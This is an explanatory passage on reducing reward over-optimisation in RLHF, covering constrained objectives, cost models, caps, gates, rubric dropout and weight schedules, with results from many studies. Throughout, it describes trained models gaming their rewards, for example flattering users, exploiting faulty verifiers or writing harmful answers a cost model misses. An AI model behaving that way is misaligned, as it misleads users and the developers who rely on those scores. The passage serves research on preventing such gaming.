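Between multiplier updates, the policy trains on an ordinary weighted sum with the multipliers as weights. A term's weight rises when the term is below its threshold and falls when the term is above it. If the threshold is an upper limit, the sum subtracts the term instead, and the multiplier grows while the term is above the limit.

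If the developer wants a term to equal its threshold, the multiplier may also go below zero. Suppose the target for feedback is 0.5, the observed average is 0.7, the step size is 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.3. Each update subtracts $0.5 \times (0.7 - 0.5) = 0.1$, so if the average stays at 0.7, four updates take the multiplier to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and then −0.1. The objective now penalises a higher feedback score, which a fixed positive weight never does, and the penalty grows until the average returns to 0.5. If feedback only had to be at least 0.5, the multiplier would stop at zero, and feedback could keep rising if the other terms pushed it up.

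### The first study of combined rewards

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran what they believe was the first study of over-optimisation with several rewards combined. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the line in the transcript, allowing for synonyms. The other was 1 if a classifier judged that the model's line had the same intent as the original, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 if not.

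The researchers replaced human judgement with an average of six other automatic metrics, three for the quality of the wording and three for its diversity. They picked these metrics so that the average would rise and then fall as training increased either reward, and did not intend it as a model of human preferences. The study is therefore evidence about how to handle a peak in quality, but not about how often peaks occur.

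The team trained on each reward alone, with five runs per reward and no KL penalty, to find the reward value at which the evaluation score peaked. The score rose and then fell in both cases. The team also plotted the evaluation score against both rewards at once, fitted a smooth surface and took its highest point. This joint proxy point differed from the two peaks found separately, which the team attributes to correlation between the rewards, since training on one also changes the other. No run had reached the joint point, so it was a prediction from the fitted surface, but its two reward values worked better as thresholds than the separate peaks did.

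The team compared several ways of formulating the problem, using thresholds of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. In the table, "closeness" means low KL divergence from the original model.

| Training maximises | Condition on each reward | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Exactly at its threshold | Best by a small margin |
| Closeness | At least its threshold | Close second |
| Weighted sum of the rewards | At most its threshold | Lower |
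| Weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL penalty | None | Lower |
| Fixed penalty for squared distance from the thresholds | None | Lower |

The comparison was reasonably fair to the fixed weights because the team chose them from ten trial runs, the same number it used to find the proxy points. Under the "at least" condition, the intent score rose past its threshold, which may explain the slightly worse result. The "at most" version was unstable. Its objective rewards the same scores that its conditions limit, which can make the multipliers swing back and forth.

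Accurate thresholds mattered. Setting them 10% too low made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off lower, while setting them 10% too high led training to push the rewards past the point where they were useful. The bounds on the multipliers help to explain the second result. In the "exactly" version, each multiplier $m_i$ stays between −1 and 1, and closeness has a weight of $2 - m_1 - m_2$. If both thresholds are out of reach, both multipliers approach 1 and the weight on closeness approaches zero, so training maximises only the two rewards.

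The constrained method was also less sensitive to training length. The team had tuned the fixed weights for runs of 128,000 steps. In runs three times as long, the evaluation score held up better with the "exactly" version than with fixed weights.

Finding the thresholds took ten preliminary runs, so the team also tried to find them within a single run of 256,000 steps. It used the Nelder–Mead method, which searches for a maximum without gradients. With two thresholds, the search keeps three candidate pairs, which form a triangle. Training moves the policy to each pair in turn, and the team measures the evaluation score there. The search then replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. If the worst pair is (0.40, 0.16) and the others are (0.44, 0.18) and (0.42, 0.20), the next candidate is (0.46, 0.22). The triangle then expands, contracts or moves,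 depending on that candidate's score.

The search reached a strong evaluation score with far less computation than the total of about 1.4 million steps needed for ten preliminary runs and a final one. In one of the runs shown, it settled on a local peak instead of the highest one. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the first triangle had a moderate chance of containing a good pair.

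The experiment used one small model and two rewards, neither of them a prediction of human approval. Every version of the method needs some access to the true objective, for instance by pausing training to ask people for ratings. The mathematical guarantees cover the average of the policies and multipliers over the whole run, rather than the one saved policy a developer deploys.

In the discussion of fixed weights, chatbot P scored 90 for helpfulness and 50 for approval, Q scored 50 and 90, and R scored 68 on both. If the developer wants maximum helpfulness with approval of at least 68, R is the best of the three. With a multiplier of $\mu$, the Lagrangian is $90 - 18\mu$ for P, $50 + 22\mu$ for Q and 68 for R. P is highest when $\mu$ is below 1 and Q is highest when it is above 1, so R never has the highest value. Under P, approval is too low, so the multiplier rises until the policy switches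 to Q. Approval is then above 68, so the multiplier falls until the policy switches back. If training spends 45% of its time at Q, approval averages exactly 68, yet every saved policy is either P or Q. Real policies change more gradually, but Moskovitz and colleagues saw large swings in a run with an "at most" constraint, and they warn that averaging over runs can hide them.

### A test with a learned reward model

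*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the "exactly" version in Gao and colleagues' gold-model set-up. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 30,000 comparisons, and proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters learned from those labels. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. The team estimated the proxy point in several preliminary runs and used the most cautious estimate as the target.

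The constraint held the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing. Training was unstable, and response lengths varied unpredictably. The team concluded that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to show where over-optimisation begins.

One explanation is that a policy can reach the same score in different ways. A feedback score of 0.5 might come from thorough answers early in training and from flattery later. The constrained objective could encourage this shift, because it rewards reaching the target with the smallest change to the model. If thorough answers would reach the target at a KL of 5 and flattery would reach it at a KL of 1, flattery would score better on the objective.

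Another result from the same study supports this explanation. In one ordinary PPO run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons involving responses whose word choices were all plausible given the reward model's training data, but on only 58% of those involving responses with at least one implausible word choice. The proxy's reliability therefore depended on the kind of response being scored, which a threshold on the average score can't control.

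The test has its own weaknesses. The team was comparing the method with a new method it had developed, which directly discourages implausible word choices and performed better. The team also changed how the existing method bounds the multipliers, and it used only one reward, so the test didn't cover joint proxy points. But the test used a learned reward model and a larger policy, which makes it more relevant to chatbots than the GPT-2 experiment.

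### Maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) constrains harm instead of approval. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and safety labels trained a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

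A limit on cost needs a fixed zero, which ordinary Bradley–Terry scores lack. The team therefore added a term to the cost model's loss for each response:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s\,C(x,y)\big),$$

where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. An unsafe response adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2, and 2.13 if its cost is −2. The cost model thus learns to give unsafe responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

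Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so the team limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

Here $R$ is the helpfulness score, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter.

Alpaca-7B went through three rounds of training, each with new labels and new reward and cost models. Crowdworkers rated 53% of its responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful before these rounds and 2.5% after. In human comparisons, its Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

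Much of that improvement could have come from the new data, since the team searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to training. A comparison within the first round is better evidence about the multiplier. The team trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the model with the adjustable multiplier still did better in GPT-4's evaluations.

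The cost model is another learned score, so training can exploit it too. The cost models ranked between 70% and 76% of test pairs correctly, and classified about 85% to 96% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. A policy could therefore satisfy the limit by writing harmful responses that the cost model classifies as safe. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale here, because people labelled few of the responses as harmful. But the study covered only single-turn conversations with an early chatbot, and each round began with a fresh cost model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also points out that *Safe RLHF* offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy its limit.

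A larger multiplier can't compensate for a harm that the cost model misses entirely. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions. The safe action has a reward and true cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and true cost of 1. The cost limit is 0, but the learned cost model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. If the developer updates the multiplier using the measured true cost, the multiplier grows forever, but it multiplies a predicted cost of 0, so the unsafe action keeps its advantage and the policy never changes. If the developer uses the learned cost instead, the multiplier never rises, and the training log shows no problem.

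### Constraints with GRPO

*Safe RLHF* used PPO. GRPO creates a further difficulty, because raising the multiplier on one term changes the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, and so changes the influence of every other term. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) analysed this effect and proposed normalising each term separately before applying the multipliers. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same approach to train robots.

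Per-term normalisation tends to magnify a term that the model has nearly mastered. A multiplier may also offset this effect, because it shrinks once its constraint is satisfied. However, normalising changes the problem slightly, so training no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly.

Girgis and colleagues tested the method on the GSM8K maths problems. Unusually, they made short answers the objective and treated correctness, format and giving a whole number as constraints. The table compares the method's share of correct answers and average answer length with those of GDPO, which uses fixed weights.

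| | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9%, 297 tokens | 77.0%, 330 | 76.8%, 127 |
| Constraints, terms added before normalising | 64.0%, 247 | 75.1%, 335 | 73.1%, 120 |
| Constraints, terms normalised separately | 71.2%, 293 | 80.2%, 350 | 88.7%, 257 |
| Constraints with PPO | 60.4%, 347 | 64.2%, 753 | 89.1%, 328 |

At the largest size, GDPO and the version that added the terms first both made answers shorter but less correct. Separate normalisation kept correctness almost as high as PPO did, with shorter answers and without training a value model.

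The team also trained a driving model with limits on collisions, leaving the drivable area and breaking rules on driving direction. Each requirement had to hold in at least 99% of cases. On real scenes from a difficult test set, the overall driving score was 0.651 before reinforcement learning, 0.445 after GRPO with equal fixed weights, and 0.774 with constraints and separate normalisation. The car stayed within the drivable area in 93% of scenes, up from 79% but short of the target. The study shows that multipliers can stop some terms from crowding out others. It doesn't test whether a model would exploit a learned constraint during training, because the constraints in both experiments were rules or results from a simulator.

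### When the scorer gets the average wrong

The strongest evidence about learned constraints in GRPO comes from *Safety as a Budget* (Bo Han, 2026). Han trained a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, with the constraints that it help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. A separate 4-billion-parameter model estimated the probability that each response was harmful or a refusal.

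A constraint needs something from a scorer that a ranking doesn't. To compare responses within a group, the scorer only has to put them in the right order. To compare an average with a limit, it also has to get the average right. Suppose the limit is $\varepsilon$ and the scorer overestimates the true rate by $b$. If the multiplier settles at a positive value below its maximum, the scorer's average equals $\varepsilon$, so the true rate is

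$$\varepsilon - b.$$

With a limit of 10%, the constraint holds the true rate at 6% if the scorer overestimates by 4 percentage points, and at 15% if it underestimates by 5 points. If $\varepsilon - b$ is lower than the policy can reach, the multiplier rises to its maximum and stays there. If $\varepsilon - b$ is higher than the rate the policy would have without the limit, the multiplier falls to zero and the limit has no effect.

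The scorer ranked responses well, but its estimate of the refusal rate on harmless requests was 18% when the true rate was 2%. The 10% limit on refusals therefore appeared impossible to meet, so the multiplier kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm. Bo Han used a few hundred labelled training responses to convert the scorer's outputs into realistic probabilities. The penalties and multiplier updates used these probabilities. The main reward kept the original scores, because the conversion gives many slightly different scores the same value and would hide differences between responses.

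The table shows averages over three runs. The harmful requests are 1,037 test prompts designed to trick the model, and the harmless ones are 100 prompts that look risky.

| | Harmful responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, original scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The limits could reduce harm below 10% on the test prompts because they applied to harder training prompts, which were selected because the original model sometimes answered them harmfully. Both constrained versions in the table normalised the terms separately. When the study added the terms before normalising them, as standard GRPO does, the multiplier cancelled out on harmful prompts, and the harm rate was 10.2% even with corrected scores.

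Another experiment distorted the probabilities from a different scorer without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power of 0.3 increased it, and both multipliers climbed to their maximum in all three runs. Cubing each probability reduced it, the multipliers fell to zero, and the harm rate was 12.2%, compared with 7.5% for the undistorted scores and 11.0% with no limits. A standard test of ranking accuracy would have given the same result for all three versions of the scorer.

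The same study shows that the final multiplier from a constrained run isn't necessarily a good fixed weight. In one run, the harm multiplier rose to about 2 and then fell to 1.42, and the resulting harm rate was 7.6%. A new run with the weight fixed at 2 gave 8.1%, but fixing it at 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as with no limit. The temporary rise in the multiplier therefore seems to have helped reduce the harm rate.

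Meta's heart predictor would overestimate how often responses receive hearts, because hearts were far more common in its training data than in real conversations. A limit based on the real frequency of hearts would therefore appear violated from the first training step. Correcting the predictor's average would fix that, but the chatbot could still earn hearts with needless goodbyes.

A correction can also go out of date, because the policy may learn new kinds of responses that the scorer misjudges differently. In the safety study, the scorer's error on harm changed during training, so the labelled responses came from several stages of an earlier run. In the 80-step run used to check the correction, the corrected estimates stayed within 3 percentage points of the true rates from step 20 onwards. A longer run would probably need fresh labels.

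### Choosing the objective and the limits

Training pushes the objective as far as the limits allow, so the objective should be the quantity that is safest to maximise. If the task has a reliable check, such as running code, the goal term is usually the best choice. For advice or companionship, which have no such check, closeness to the original model is safer, though the test with a learned reward model shows that it isn't enough on its own. Predicted feedback is a poor objective even with a minimum on correctness, because any exploit that keeps correctness above the minimum still increases the objective.

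A term that is easy to satisfy, like brevity in the GSM8K experiment, can be the objective if the harder terms have minimums. But training then provides little incentive to improve correctness beyond its minimum. If the minimum is 85% and the model could reach 92%, it may stay near 85% and write shorter answers.

Most constraint terms have an obvious side to bound. Unsafe responses and length need a maximum, and correct formatting needs a minimum. Feedback needs a maximum at or below its joint proxy point. When the goal term is the objective, a maximum on feedback avoids the contradiction in the unstable "at most" version, because the objective no longer rewards feedback directly. The developer may also want a minimum, in case training for correctness makes the chatbot curt. With a range of 0.4 to 0.5, feedback gains weight below 0.4, loses it above 0.5 and isn't pushed steadily in either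 direction in between, so the multipliers should reverse direction less often than with an exact target.

Scores from a Bradley–Terry model have an arbitrary zero, so the developer should subtract the average score of the original model's responses to the same prompt before setting a threshold. The threshold then applies to improvement over the original model. A developer who can identify the suspect part of a reward can limit that part alone. *IR³* (2026) proposes estimating how much of the reward comes from exploits and setting a maximum for that amount, with a multiplier that rises when the policy exceeds that maximum.

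The multipliers are also worth logging. A multiplier that climbs steadily to its maximum suggests the threshold is out of reach or the scorer's average is wrong, and labelling a few hundred responses can show which. One that stays at zero may mean the policy already satisfies the limit or the scorer can't detect the violations.

All these limits apply to averages, so they can miss harm to a small group. If 98% of users receive responses with a feedback score of 0.4, and the other 2% receive flattery that scores 5.4, the average is 0.5. Separate limits for different kinds of prompts or users would help if the developer knew which groups to separate.

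## Capping and gating the feedback reward

A developer can keep the weights fixed and change how each response's feedback score counts, instead of limiting the average feedback score. In the business-plan example, response A explains the plan's flaw and response B flatters the user. B wins when its feedback score $f$ is 2, but any of three changes to the feedback term puts A ahead again.

| Feedback term | A's total | B's total |
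|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Cap: scores above 1 count as 1 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Gate: feedback counts only if the goal score is at least 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Log-sigmoid curve with a reference level of 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The cap limits how much reward B can get from flattery. The gate removes that reward entirely, because B's goal score is only 0.6. The log-sigmoid flattens as the score rises, so the top part of B's score adds little reward.

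### Choosing the level of a cap

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested capping a learned reward at 5 while training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO. Without a cap, the reward kept rising while a separate judge model chose the policy's answers less and less often. The cap substantially reduced this decline, and so did increasing the KL penalty tenfold.

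A cap of 5 can't simply be reused with another reward model, because the scores may be on a different scale. If ordinary responses score around −3, they may never reach the cap, and if they score around 8, they all receive the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from it. As with a constraint's threshold, the developer can set the cap relative to the starting model's score, but still has to decide how far above that score it should be.

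Setting the cap from recent scores can fail badly. Fu and colleagues clipped the reward to within one standard deviation of its running average. After one pass through the training data, the judge almost never preferred the resulting model to the starting model, and its answers were more than three times as long. This probably happened because the cap rises with the policy's scores. With a standard deviation of 1, the cap is 3 when the average is 2, and 7 once training has pushed the average to 6.

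Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, estimate the range from the current group of responses. They study judges that check a response against several written criteria and score each criterion by how much more likely the judge is to answer "yes" than "no". With Mistral-7B as the judge, responses that met a criterion scored on average 22 points above those that didn't, but this gap had a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria, so equally weighted criteria had unequal influence. Using the true labels to give every criterion the same gap reduced the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies noise.

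One alternative clips each criterion's scores to a range between the group's typical low and high scores, which limits how far any one criterion can separate two responses. This method ranked responses better than the others tested. But the range shifts as the policy changes, so although clipping can keep one criterion from dominating, it may not stop a shortcut that most of the group already uses.

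### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a smooth alternative to a cap. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ is the response's score and $r_{\text{ref}}$ the reference's. They use the logarithm of that probability as the reward:

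$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

The logarithm is used because of the KL penalty. Under a penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by $e^{u/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Since $u$ is the log of the probability that the response is good, the factor equals that probability when $\beta = 1$.

Raising a centred score from −2 to 0 increases $u$ by 1.43, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.11, so training gains most from improving weak responses. If two responses would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, a reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably. At $\beta = 1$, the raw score still makes the second response ten times likelier relative to the first, while the transformed score makes it only 1.01 times likelier.

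The transformation also makes the sum of the terms equal to the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect, provided the judgements are independent once the response is fixed. This is because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For example, one response might beat its references with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have the same total, but the transformed sum is higher for the first, which has an 81% chance of being good in both respects, compared with 45% for the second.

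Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, using half of each set to train the reward models. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, varying the strength of the KL penalty across many runs. For helpfulness alone, the reference level was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness alone, it was the score of a stock refusal. In both cases, policies trained on the transformed reward did better than those trained on the raw one at every KL divergence, as judged by a larger reward model and a separate PaLM 2 model. They also relied less on two shortcuts, writing answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

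They then combined the two rewards and compared the result with the best of nine weighted sums. Instead of setting weights, the developer chooses a reference level for each transformed term, and a higher level for helpfulness makes that term flatten later. The transformed sum more often produced responses that beat the starting model's median on both measures. It did so even at small KL divergences, where over-optimisation is slight, so the "and" effect probably explains the gain there. The evaluator in this test had learned from the same preference data as the reward models and may share some of their errors.

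Neither half of the method worked alone. Centring the scores made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without centring made results worse.

### A reward with a floor as well as a ceiling

The log-sigmoid can't rise above zero, but it has no lower limit. Fu and colleagues argue for limits on both sides, because very large rewards, positive or negative, make PPO's value model hard to train. Their reward is the probability itself,

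$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}),$$

which lies between 0 and 1. They compared it with other rewards on two chatbot benchmarks after one pass through the data. The first column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model to the starting model, adjusted for length.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
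| Clipped around the running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The log-sigmoid prevented the collapse but did little better than the starting model. This comparison used a single weak KL penalty, while the earlier results covered a range of penalties, so the two don't conflict. During a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with the rescaled reward but stayed steady with the sigmoid.

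The sigmoid mainly kept the policy good for longer, which makes the timing of early stopping less critical. It did little to improve the best checkpoint. The experiments also suggest capping the reward model's score at about 1.4 points above the reference's, which corresponds to about an 80% predicted chance of beating the reference. Above that level, the scores no longer tracked the judge's preferences well.

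The sigmoid helped less with GRPO. The win rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw reward and ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid. For Qwen3-4B, the raw reward finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues suggest that much of the sigmoid's benefit comes from stabilising the value model, which GRPO lacks. GRPO also divides by the group's spread, which may matter because it cancels the sigmoid's flattening when a group contains two responses that differ only in feedback. A hard cap at 1 would instead give centred scores of 5 and 6 the same reward, so neither response would gain an advantage.

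A floor is also less suitable for safety than for feedback. Improving a response from 6 points below the reference to 2 points below raises the log-sigmoid by 3.9 but the sigmoid by only 0.12. The sigmoid therefore adds little reward for improving the worst responses, and other terms in the sum can easily offset their low safety scores.

### Matching the score of a human answer

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replace the maximum with a target. For each prompt they take a human-approved answer $y_d$, called a demonstration, and reward the policy for matching its score:

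$$R'(x,y) = -\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y_d)\big)^2.$$

If a demonstration for the business-plan prompt had a feedback score of 0.6, A would get 0 and B would get −1.96. With several rewards, the method applies the formula to each one, rescales the results and adds them.

In their two-reward test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned preference score and a reward for short summaries.

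| Training reward | Preference score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, for comparison | 4.14 | 40 |
| Maximise preference | 5.64 | 95 |
| Match preference | 4.17 | 138 |
| Maximise a tuned weighted sum of preference and brevity | 4.68 | 50 |
| Match preference and length | 4.23 | 39 |

A judge model rated the summaries on success, factual accuracy, naturalness and verbosity. On these ratings, matching both rewards came as close to the demonstrations as the tuned sum did, without a search for the right weight. But matching the preference score alone produced summaries more than three times as long as the demonstrations. A policy can therefore reach the target score while behaving quite differently from the people whose demonstrations set it.

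Maximising the preference score did not cause clear over-optimisation in this task, so the test is better evidence about balancing rewards than about exploited reward-model errors. Over-optimisation did occur in a separate test on positive film reviews, where maximising a sentiment score without a KL penalty made the text unnatural. Matching the demonstrations' scores kept it readable. The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and it penalises a response that is better than the demonstration if the reward model scores it higher.

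### Gates and the scores that open them

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbot, describes a well-known early gate. Training used only the safety score if the prompt was tagged as one that might provoke an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used only the helpfulness score. Helpfulness therefore could not make up for a safety score below the threshold. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but they made up only 55% of all unsafe responses. Training would score the other unsafe responses on helpfulness alone unless their prompts were tagged.

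The conditional length reward used with GDPO is also a gate, and Meta's researchers suggested another, which would reward hearts only on helpful replies. More recent gates use criteria that a judge model checks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria against known exploits and sets the reward to zero if the response violates any of them.

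A gate increases the reward for exploiting errors in the score that opens it. Without a gate, B gains 0.05 by raising its goal score from 0.6 to 0.7. With the gate at 0.7, the same increase also unlocks the feedback reward, so B gains 0.45 and its total reaches 0.99, above A's 0.79. If B can get the extra 0.1 by exploiting an error in the goal score, the gate makes the reward for doing so nine times as large. Adding the cap of 1 would reduce B's total to 0.79, the same as A's.

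In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training with a faulty automatic check raised the share of responses that the check accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The experiment had no learned feedback term, but a gate that depended on such a check would have opened for almost every response by the end of training, even though nearly all of them were wrong.

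A gate can also open too rarely. If a response must meet five independent criteria and has a 50% chance of meeting each, it has about a 3% chance of passing. In a group of eight responses, there is a 78% chance that none passes, in which case the gated reward gives GRPO no training signal on that prompt. *What Broke & Why* recommends giving partial credit while a model's reward is stuck at zero, and adding a correctness gate later if the model starts exploiting the other rewards.

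### Judging criteria together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the effect of changing only how the same criteria are combined. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model judged both, and the results for trained models are averages over three runs.

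| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| All criteria in one rewritten group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
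| One overall score for the original list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Putting the same criteria into all-or-nothing groups removed the reward for naming an item. Neither changing the weights nor making the answers 42% shorter helped. A failure clause voids a whole group if the answer does something specified, such as delaying urgent care.

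The hard gate may not be essential, since partial credit and a single overall score did about as well. All of these versions stop rewarding each criterion separately, but none came close to the original model's appropriateness. The paper attributes the remaining loss to the groups' scores still being added together, so that extra material still earns reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version with one group has nothing to add together and did no better. About two thirds of that version's groups of responses also received identical rewards, which is the weak signal one would expect from a demanding gate.

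### Leaving criteria out at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) omits a random selection of the judge's criteria at each training step. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is omitted, while a generally better answer still scores well. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

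The team trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions. A weaker judge supplied the reward, and a stronger one measured quality on separate benchmarks. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's average quality score between steps 400 and 600, after over-optimisation had begun.

| Criteria omitted | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
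| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Omitting some of the criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with every criterion in use and 16.4 points with half omitted. Omitting 60% lowered the medical score to 27.7%, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most produced an even lower medical score, 27.0%.

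Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being omitted, all three are omitted together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried omitting similar criteria as a group, and report higher quality in all six combinations of subject and model size.

Most of these results come from single runs, and the smaller gains could be chance. When the team repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria omitted independently, the two scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, a larger difference than the medical gain in the table. The repeated runs also gave conflicting results on whether omitting blocks was better. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are more convincing.

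The method needs a reward with several parts. If the feedback term is a single learned score, omitting it on half the steps is roughly the same as halving its weight.

### Errors within the permitted range

Caps and gates don't correct a reward model's mistakes about responses that stay below the cap or pass the gate. If a flattering answer and an honest one both deserve 0.5 but the flattering one scores 0.9, a cap at 1 doesn't reduce the error. A cap below 0.9 would reduce it, but would also remove the reward for real improvements above the cap.

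Scores from Meta's heart predictor averaged under 0.03, so even with a cap of 0.03, a needless goodbye that raised a reply's score from 0.01 to 0.03 would have increased the reward. The proposed helpfulness gate would block that increase only if the goodbye pushed the reply's helpfulness score below the threshold, and a short "bye" at the end of an otherwise useful reply would probably pass.

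## Changing the weights during training

Fixed weights have to suit the whole run, even though their effect changes as the model learns. For example, the feedback term can dominate training once most answers are correct. A developer can instead change the weights during the run. The result depends mainly on the signal used to adjust them, which could be the step count, the training scores, the gradients, the reward model's uncertainty or an evaluation that training doesn't use.

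### Moving the weights by the clock

A schedule changes the weights at set steps. *DeepSeek-R1* describes one that limits reward hacking by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

The general prompts that the reward models score were also used only in those 400 steps, so the schedule worked by adding prompts as well as rewards. Under GRPO, this schedule is more effective than a small coefficient, because the coefficient cancels on any prompt where only the reward model's score varies.

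Over the whole stage, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. Its CodeForces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, so the finished model avoided the fall in CodeForces performance that had accompanied the rising helpfulness reward. But these figures don't isolate the effect of the schedule, and AlpacaEval relies on a language-model judge that may favour the same kinds of responses as the reward model. DeepSeek-AI justifies the limit by its experience of reward hacking rather than by comparing different limits. Lambert reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed the same sequence of training stages, though not necessarily with the same 400-step limit.

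A step count doesn't respond to what happens in the run. With a higher learning rate or a weaker reward model, 400 steps might be far too many. But the policy's outputs can change the training scores and can't change the step count.

### Progress on the rewards

Lu and colleagues proposed two rules for adjusting the weights in response to the training run. The first uses hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of results covers, which is an area when there are two objectives. Suppose one checkpoint scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. Measured from zero, they cover rectangles of 0.40 and 0.54 that overlap by 0.30, for a total of 0.64. A new checkpoint with scores of 0.75 and 0.8 increases the total to 0.685, a gain of 0.045. One with scores of 0.7 and 0.5 adds nothing, because the first checkpoint matches or beats it on both objectives.

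After each step, the method scores the policy on validation prompts and calculates the gain in hypervolume, $\Delta \mathrm{HV}$, over the best results so far. It then multiplies the total reward in the next step by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV}).$$

The factor is 0.57 when the gain is 0.045 and 0.5 when there is no gain. Lu and colleagues added the minimum of 0.5 because a factor of zero led to longer and less accurate responses.

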